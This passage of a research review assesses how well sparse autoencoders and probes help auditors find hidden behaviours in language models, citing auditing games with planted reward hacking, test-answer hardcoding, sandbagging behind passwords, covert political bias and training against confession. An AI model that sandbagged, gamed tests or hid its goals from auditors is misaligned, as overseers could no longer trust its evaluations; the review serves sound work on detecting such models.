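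They did find a difference that the label scores missed. For each latent, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but was usually lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. The random models' latents responded to particular tokens, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

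Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, made much the same point. The title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which researchers found "activity" in a dead salmon by leaving out the correction for multiple tests. One commenter argued that "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of label for a language model to write and check, so a random network can score well even if all its latents have labels of this kind. Another blamed the evaluation and expected latents from random networks to look much worse when inspected.

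The thread also quotes a control from the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but few others they could interpret, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone has. Heap and colleagues' entropy results are compatible with that conclusion, and their paper states that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

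An auditor risks mistaking a property of the text for something the model has learned. Suppose a latent separates honeypot prompts from ordinary ones because honeypots often contain the word "confidential". An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model would probably have a latent that separates them just as well. The auditor could then say that the prompts differ in wording, but not that the model has learned to recognise tests. This check requires access to the model's architecture and enough computation to train a second SAE, but not a second language model.

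### How knockoffs work

Random SAEs and random models are baselines for whole dictionaries. *Model-X knockoffs*, a method from statistics, instead give every latent its own baseline. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), Enkhbayar used them to look for SAE latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative.

The method begins by making a decoy, or knockoff, for each latent without looking at the reviews' sentiment. The decoys have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do. The decoy of latent A also has the same correlation with latent B as latent A itself has. More strictly, swapping any set of latents with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. If the latents follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the decoys are

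$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^{\top}, \qquad L L^{\top} = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S ,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the latents' values on one text, $U$ is random noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix. Larger entries in $S$ make each decoy less similar to its own latent, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

Next, a classifier learns to predict sentiment from the latents and decoys together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight on its decoy, the statistic for the latent is

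$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

A latent that adds nothing to the others is interchangeable with its decoy, so its $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Let $n_+(t)$ be the number of latents with $W$ of at least $t$, and $n_-(t)$ the number with $W$ of $-t$ or less. Because of this symmetry, $n_-(t)$ is an estimate of how many of the $n_+(t)$ latents are useless. The method selects every latent with $W$ of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

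$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q .$$

For example, suppose that 30 latents have $W$ of at least 0.2 and four have $W$ of −0.2 or less. The ratio is (1 + 4)/30, or about 0.17, which is too high for $q = 0.1$. If 20 latents have $W$ of at least 0.3 and only one has $W$ of −0.3 or less, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20, or 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 is acceptable. Choosing the threshold this way keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ however the latents are correlated, as long as the decoys are valid.

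### Testing the conclusions about 129 latents

Enkhbayar used 4,096 film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The analysis covered the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations of all 32,768 would have taken far more reviews. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it.

The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions to 10%. It doesn't limit the share in any one set, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false. For example, if four sets in five contained no false discoveries and half the discoveries in every fifth set were false, the average would still be 10%. The set also depends on the random numbers in the decoys, and Enkhbayar reports results for only one random seed.

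The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but missing the threshold doesn't show that a latent is either. Some latents may have effects too small to detect with 4,096 reviews. Others may duplicate information, since the method measures what each latent adds to all the others. If two latents carried exactly the same information about sentiment, neither would add anything to the other, and both would miss the threshold. Others may respond reliably to something other than sentiment, such as French text.

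The study appears to have missed some informative latents. $W$ was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for the other 180. If uninformative latents are equally likely to have a positive or negative $W$, at most about 180 of the 332 should be uninformative, which leaves at least about 150 informative ones. The study selected only 129, and about a tenth of those may be uninformative.

Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values of $W$ as a sign of latents that are misleading about sentiment. But the method relies on useless latents sometimes scoring lower than their decoys by chance, so some negative values are expected even if no latent is misleading.

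The paper's large effect size, a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the selected and unselected latents, is weak support for its selection because the latents were selected based on $W$ and the effect size compares the same values of $W$. Normally distributed random numbers, split into the top quarter and the rest, would have a $d$ of about 2.7 by the same formula. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak support, because it was measured on the reviews used to train the classifier.

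The decoys are a poor match for SAE activations, which are zero on most texts and never negative in the usual designs. Normally distributed decoys are almost never exactly zero and are often negative. The guarantee requires each latent to be interchangeable with its decoy, but one of the selected latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs, so counting zeros would be enough to tell it from its decoy. Enkhbayar acknowledges using a normal distribution as a stand-in, but elsewhere claims to need no assumption of normality. We can't tell from this one experiment whether the mismatch raises or lowers the number of false discoveries. Researchers could find out by generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents and checking how many others the method selects.

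Choosing the most active latents doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the choice didn't depend on the reviews' sentiment. But it excluded more than 98% of the dictionary, including the rare latents that matter most in many audits. A latent that fires on one input in 10,000 with a strength of 10 has an average activation of 0.001. The lowest average among the ten latents with the highest $W$ was about 100 times that.

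Even with perfect decoys, the knockoff method is badly suited to finding a single important latent. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a threshold is acceptable at $q = 0.1$ only if at least ten latents pass it. If exactly one latent marked a hidden behaviour, however clearly, the method would usually select nothing, and an auditor might take this as evidence that the behaviour is absent. A Bonferroni test could find that latent. Knockoffs make more sense for choosing a group of latents to study further.

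Finally, all of these tests are about association. Enkhbayar notes that a latent can be associated with sentiment without being causally important.

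## Causal tests: whether the model uses a feature

A latent can track the sentiment of film reviews perfectly even if nothing later in the model depends on it. To find out whether the model uses what a latent represents, researchers change the latent while the model is running and check how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

There are three common ways to change a latent:

- *Ablation* sets it to zero, or to its average value.
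- *Steering* sets it to a chosen value, usually a high one.
- *Patching* gives it the value that it has on a different input.

If $x$ is the activation and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, changing the latent's value from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ gives

$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j .$$

This formula keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast it with replacing the whole activation by the SAE's edited reconstruction, where the output can change because of the edit or because of the missing part. The missing part alone can have a large effect. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with an unedited reconstruction, and the model's most likely next token stayed the same only 67% of the time. A simple check on the formula is to run the whole procedure with $z_j'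 = z_j$, which should change nothing.

The formula also shows that setting an inactive latent to zero has no effect. Auditors can therefore learn from this ablation only on inputs where the latent fires, while steering works on any input.

An auditor can use these edits to ask whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour, whether it changes only the intended behaviour, and whether the unmodified model uses that latent to produce the behaviour.

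Almost any large change to an activation will alter the output, so changing a feature's latent is evidence that the model uses the feature only if the effect is larger than that of changing random latents by a similar amount. Researchers also measure what else the edit changes, to check that it affects only the intended behaviour. The RAVEL benchmark does this for facts about entities, although some partly random SAEs scored as well on it as trained ones.

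It is harder to show that the unmodified model works the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one of the better tests, an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer. The features came from a transcoder, a network that imitates parts of the model, rather than from an SAE. But the original model produced the answer, so a badly wrong transcoder would probably have predicted effects that did not occur.

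Steering results are ambiguous when several properties occur together. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which steering a model towards or away from test awareness moved a measure of awareness in the expected direction. They point out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way. The same objection applies to an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing test-awareness features made misconduct more frequent. It suggests that the model uses something those features represent, but not that this is a belief about being tested.

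### A patch that works by an unused route

An edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour even if the unmodified model works differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example of this, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the model's output is the sum of the last two:

$$g(h) = h_2 + h_3 .$$

Input A produces the activation $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The difference in output comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

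Now suppose a latent has the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and its value is $v^\top h$. The value is $\sqrt{2}$ on A and 0 on B, so the latent distinguishes the inputs perfectly. Patching its value from A into B gives

$$h_B' = (0,0,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0) ,$$

and the output becomes 1, as it is for A. An auditor might conclude that the model uses this latent. But the third coordinate, which normally makes the difference, is still zero. The patch has moved information from a coordinate that the model ignores to one that is normally inactive.

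Ablation would also mislead. Removing the latent from A gives $(2,0,1) - (1,1,0) = (1,-1,1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The latent therefore passes both tests, although it has no part in the model's normal computation.

Patching each coordinate separately would reveal the problem. Copying the first or second coordinate from A to B leaves the output at 0, while copying the third raises it to 1. This check is much harder in a real model, because nobody knows in advance which directions the model ignores and which are inactive. The example shows that a patch can succeed in this way, but not how often this happens with trained SAEs.

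Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses. Suppose two latents both represent that a prompt is a test, and later layers respond to whichever is stronger. If they are equally strong, ablating only one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence for an absence claim unless the auditor has also ablated the likely alternatives together.

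### Latents that predict wrong answers

Similarly, a latent that predicts a model's mistakes may not cause them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. They used Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters, which averaged 44% and 59% accuracy respectively. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

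Multiple-choice questions make the effect of an edit easy to measure. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the margin

$$m = s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{wrong}} ,$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's score for the correct letter and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest score for any wrong letter. The model is right when the margin is positive.

The latents did contain information about errors. Classifiers that used up to 1,000 latents on the last token of the prompt could tell wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

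To choose latents for editing, Nourbakhsh and colleagues started with 81,304 that helped predict errors or related measures, such as the model's uncertainty. They repeated the questions with different formats and answer orders, and excluded latents that depended strongly on the format, the order, the letter of the correct answer or the topic. After this and other filters, 2,205 remained, and they kept the best 300. From these they selected 55 for which

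$$z_j\, d_j^\top (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

was consistently positive, consistently negative or especially large. Here $u$ is the direction that raises the score of an answer letter, so the formula estimates how much the latent directly favours the correct answer.

They then edited one latent at a time, using up to ten test prompts per setting, the ones on which the latent was most active. They made five edits on each prompt: setting the latent to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two and four standard deviations. For comparison, they also edited random active latents and latents chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a published method for detecting false statements by language models.

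| Latents | Tokens edited | Edits | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE | Last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

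Editing the selected latents on the question and options corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. The confidence interval for this difference excludes zero, so the selected latents seem to have more influence. But the advantage partly reflects repeated successes on the same prompts, since the 35 corrections by selected latents came from only 14 latent-prompt combinations, while the 8 by random latents came from 8. If each combination is counted once, the rates are about 0.38% and 0.29%. Editing the selected latents on the last token changed the margin less than editing random ones did.

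The edits corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, but this is weak evidence because the totals combine edits that raise a latent with edits that remove it. Better evidence against a stable cause of errors is that edits to the selected latents were not detectably more consistent in the direction of their effect, across formats and answer orders, than edits to random latents.

HalluSAE's latents changed the margin about ten times as much as the others, but didn't correct detectably more answers. HalluSAE's latents predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for randomly chosen latents, so information about errors seems to be spread across much of the dictionary. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that 95.5% of HalluSAE's latents failed their filter for formatting and similar artefacts. But a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, so about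 59% of all latents would fail if the measures were independent.

The study edited only one latent at a time, so it can't rule out that groups of latents cause errors together.

### Correcting missed medical emergencies

A model may also represent a danger but fail to act on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing a model's internal state can correct such failures. They used 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 65 of the 144, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

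The researchers compared four methods. *Concept steering* used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled concepts. They changed the 20 concepts most relevant to each type of hazard. For *SAE steering*, they trained an SAE on Qwen and raised the 20 latents most associated with hazards to the average values those latents had in correctly detected cases. The last two methods, *activation patching* and a *truthfulness direction*, both added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to Qwen's activations, at neighbouring layers. The table shows the best result reported for each method, with random concepts as a comparison for concept steering:

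| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

SAE steering had no effect, even though 3,695 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were significantly associated with hazards. Doubling the values didn't help. Steering produced no corrections in 79 attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate extends to 4.6%.

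Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. This is possible, but the SAE was also very poor. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens, about an eightieth of the smallest amount in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on agreement between SAEs, and an average of 1,455 latents were active on each token. They also report that no output changed. If they mean the full text of the answers, this is surprising, because they passed the activations through the SAE's decoder, and reconstruction error alone would normally change some wording. An extreme edit would have shown whether the edits were reaching the model.

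The truthfulness direction did best, but its result is probably inflated. The researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and their comparison doesn't count false alarms on harmless cases. Many of the "missed" hazards may also be scoring errors. When the researchers extended the list of phrases that count as recommending urgent action, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73% without any steering.

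The study therefore provides little evidence about well-trained SAEs. It does show that an auditor can find thousands of latents associated with a danger and still fail to change the model's response to it by intervening on the 20 most promising.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

An edit can also fail because the latent never fires when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a toy model with eight dimensions and 32 artificial features, 22 of which the model represented well. The study has a single author, and nearly all its evidence comes from toy models.

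Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each. One allowed four active latents per input and worked well. The other was deliberately weak and allowed 13, although inputs had only 1.6 active features on average. Bal paired each of the 22 features with the latent whose direction was most similar, ignoring sign. For each pair, Bal then presented the feature alone on 500 inputs and set the latent to zero.

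In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were what Bal calls *causally inert*: they never fired, so ablating them had no effect. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed a standard matching threshold (a cosine of 0.90), but only one of the 17 passed it.

The numbers also changed when Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation. This time, 18 of the weak SAE's 22 matches passed the threshold, and three of those 18 were inert. The good SAE again had two inert latents among 22 matches. The figure of 17 therefore applies to one badly trained SAE and is not a typical rate.

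The good SAE has inert latents because the toy model stored some features in opposite pairs, with directions $d$ and $-d$. A latent with the direction $d$ has an absolute cosine of 1 with both features, but its encoder produces a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. The SAE sets negative values to zero, so the latent fires for only one of the two features.

Steering can still work for the other feature, because setting the latent to a negative value adds $-d$. In one case, ablating a latent had no effect on a feature, but setting it to a negative value changed that feature about 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. Successful steering therefore does not guarantee that a latent can be used to monitor a feature.

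The matching method may partly explain this result. An SAE that can't use negative values would probably need another latent to reconstruct the second feature, and a comparison that accounted for signs might have found it.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. With a lower threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired on the test prompts. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of one in seven is roughly 3% to 51%, so this result gives almost no information about how common inert latents are in real SAEs. But checking whether a latent fires on examples of its concept is easy and worth doing before any ablation.

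### A bound on the model's loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether an SAE as a whole, rather than any individual latent, preserves a model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and leave the later layers unchanged. The resulting proxy gives an upper bound on the original model's average loss.

The loss on a token is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess, which keeps the loss within a range of width $\Delta$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The bound has three ingredients:

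- The *proxy risk* $R(h_G)$ is the average loss of a proxy that can use only a pool $G$ of latents. The pool contains every latent that ranked among the 64 strongest on some token of a separate calibration text.
- The *reconstruction gap* $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and a proxy that can use all latents.
- The *support mismatch* $\eta$ is the probability that a new text requires a latent outside the pool.

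The original model's risk $R(M)$ is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the proxy with all latents. The two proxies differ only when there is a mismatch, and then by at most $\Delta$. Therefore

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

The full theorem adds a margin for estimating these quantities from a sample of $N$ texts, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The table shows the bound for Llama-3-8B without this margin:

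| Layer | Proxy risk (bits) | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Mismatch | Bound (bits) | Same most likely token as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 47% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67% |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal consider a bound informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly. For the four layers they tested from 4 to 16, no amount of test data they used gave an informative bound. At layer 30, the bound with 10,000 test texts was 7.92 bits, including the margin. The bounds for the early layers may have been poor partly because the researchers kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, which the SAEs weren't necessarily designed for. For GPT-2, the choice of layer made much less difference.

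The standard is lenient, since layer 24 can meet it even though the proxy and the original model predict different most likely tokens more than half the time. Testing the model directly on the same 10,000 texts also gives a tighter limit on its loss, 5.50 bits, than the bound does. The bound is meant to show whether the SAE keeps enough information for useful predictions, and the reconstruction gap is more informative about this than whether a layer meets the standard.

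Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual latents. The formula doesn't include labels, so mislabeling every latent would leave the bound unchanged. The certificate can also miss absorption, because a dictionary whose "dog" latent never fires on poodles can still reconstruct every activation perfectly.

Like the reconstruction error, the bound is an average over ordinary text, so it is also insensitive to rare behaviour.

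## Complete audits in which the answer is known

Tests of coverage, labels and causal role each check one part of an audit. They don't show how often a whole audit reaches the right conclusion, and neither do ordinary audits, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore use *auditing games*, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal, and a blue team that doesn't know the property tries to find it. Some games also include harmless models, so that the organisers can count false alarms as well as hits and misses.

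### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in whatever scores the model's answers). Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 19% to 99%. All the teams examined the same model, so the result is hard to generalise to other hidden objectives. The exercise included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often the teams would suspect a model without a hidden objective.

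SAEs were one kind of tool in this game, alongside behavioural tests and analysis of the training data, so the three successes don't show that SAEs were necessary. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Outside auditors often can't see the training data, though, so a tool that reads activations could be more useful to them.

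An AI agent can play such a game many times, starting afresh each time, whereas people can play only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools that played the same game repeatedly. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

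In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then tested the model and found that it does. The conclusion is based on the model's behaviour, so a wrong label would have wasted some of the agent's time but would not have made the conclusion false.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* extends this kind of test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training makes it less likely to admit this. The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and the researchers test whether it does better with an extra tool, adding one at a time. The agent makes ten guesses at the end of each run, which succeeds if any guess is right. Each tool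 is tested 16 times per model, for a total of 896 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second language model to write varied text openings for the target model to complete. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

The effect of interpretability tools as a group depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Five tools, including SAEs, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points.

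The best case for SAEs was a model that argues against regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time on any one model, but the researchers chose this example from 56 models. Luck is less likely, though, because the SAE tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, this was one of 12 models that the researchers had used to tune their tools, and three other tools succeeded on it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

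The weak overall result may be partly due to the agent's limitations. One model cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. For this model, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have asked about competitive programming specifically.

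The SAE may also have been at fault. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained it on the original Llama model before anyone planted the behaviours. It could have learned latents for concepts involved in a planted behaviour, such as AI regulation, but not for anything that the later training added.

*AuditBench* measures only whether an auditor finds the behaviour planted in each of its 56 models. It does not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would score well but would be useless to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

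### Sandbagging and false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a blue team had 160 person-hours to tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The red team made five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had some odd habits.

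The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, so its recall was 50% and its precision 25%. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues point out that five models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

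The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers examined the two sandbaggers with Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama model. Some of the most active latents on the tests had labels that mentioned programming errors, hedging or refusal. Such latents appeared more often in the sandbaggers than in the original model, where more of the top latents concerned step-by-step reasoning.

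One latent, which the label describes as "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", looked especially promising. In one sandbagger it was more active on the tests, relative to ordinary chat, than in the original model or in the same model with the password. There were several problems with it as evidence, however:

- It wasn't among the most active latents, so an auditor looking only at those would not have seen it.
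- Its activity corresponded only weakly to how much the model was underperforming.
- It was less active than normal on ordinary chat, and the difference on tests appeared only after the researchers corrected for this.
- The comparison used the original model and the password, neither of which the blue team had.

The SAE could also have caused a false alarm. On the same tests, the most active latent in the original Llama model had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request. The model hadn't refused anything, and the latent wasn't among the top 20 on ordinary chat. A blue team that saw this in an unknown model might well have taken it as a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped. They didn't apply the SAE to the three harmless models, so they have no estimate of its false-alarm rate.

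Linear probes, a simpler kind of detector, also had trouble in this game. The blue team trained them to recognise deception, and the probe scores were clearly higher on one of the sandbaggers. But the probes missed the other, and the harmless models' odd habits also set them off. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct result.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

An auditor who knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it can train a classifier directly on the model's activations instead of using an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The sae-probes benchmark comes from this study.

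To build an SAE probe, they first ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between the two classes:

$$\Delta_j = \left|\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{no}}\right| .$$

They trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activations themselves.

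Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have unfairly favoured the SAEs. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one with the best score on validation data, and only then looks at its test score. An SAE probe is useful if adding it to the practitioner's options raises that test score.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This isn't surprising, because the SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would do better under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They tried as few as two training examples, classes that made up as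 little as 5% of the data, and training sets with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

In eight other tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Ordinary logistic regression again did better than the SAE probes. One SAE probe was supposed to recognise the phrase "living room", and its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved the results on two of the three tasks where this was tried, including this one.

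*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage whenever the researchers found a strong baseline. These results don't settle how SAEs or the baselines would perform on very rare concepts, because a class that makes up 5% of the data is still 500 times as common as one that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 texts.

### Detecting harmful intent

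Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in 2025 on a safety task, detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (attempts to get round the model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

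Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the SAE could be working as intended and the linear probe could be combining many features. Or the model may have such a feature that the SAE failed to learn. A linear probe they trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information that a better choice of latents would not recover.

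The SAE's one benefit was that it helped the researchers notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts (for example, in whether they ended in brackets), which they then removed. Removing these differences may also have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned to detect the formatting. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets without SAEs.

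After these and other negative results, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with these results. Ordinary probes also beat SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k and in Klotz and colleagues' tests on images. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the growing number of negative results as its motivation. None of these studies repeated the test on harmful intent.

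Marks disputes what the probing experiments show about SAEs. He argues that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into human concepts, a probe that uses only a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that uses all the information in the activations. The experiments would then be testing a hypothesis about classifiers rather than SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Under either view, an ordinary probe is the better choice for an auditor who has labelled examples.

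### Using SAEs to discover unknown concepts

An auditor can't train a probe for a problem that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) base their defence of SAEs on this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results on SAEs from the positive ones. They include auditing and safety among the uses that would benefit.

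The distinction fits much of the evidence. The probing studies started with a known concept, and SAEs did worse than the alternatives, while nobody had told the investigator to look for the bottled water, the bias against AI regulation or the stray brackets. But *AuditBench* is also a discovery task, since the agent doesn't know which behaviour it is looking for. SAEs helped little there, while tools that only prompted the model helped a lot. So SAEs can produce discoveries, but it isn't clear that they do so better than methods that need fewer resources. Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures, a narrower use than auditing a model for any possible problem.

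Each discovery made with an SAE also needs a separate test, strict enough to account for the number of leads. The test should not depend on the SAE, because checking the same latent again would repeat any error in its label.

Following up a false lead takes time, even if the test rules it out. In *AuditBench*, one interpretability tool steered the target model towards honesty, which made the model confess to misconduct it hadn't committed. Agents with this tool succeeded in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents with chat alone.

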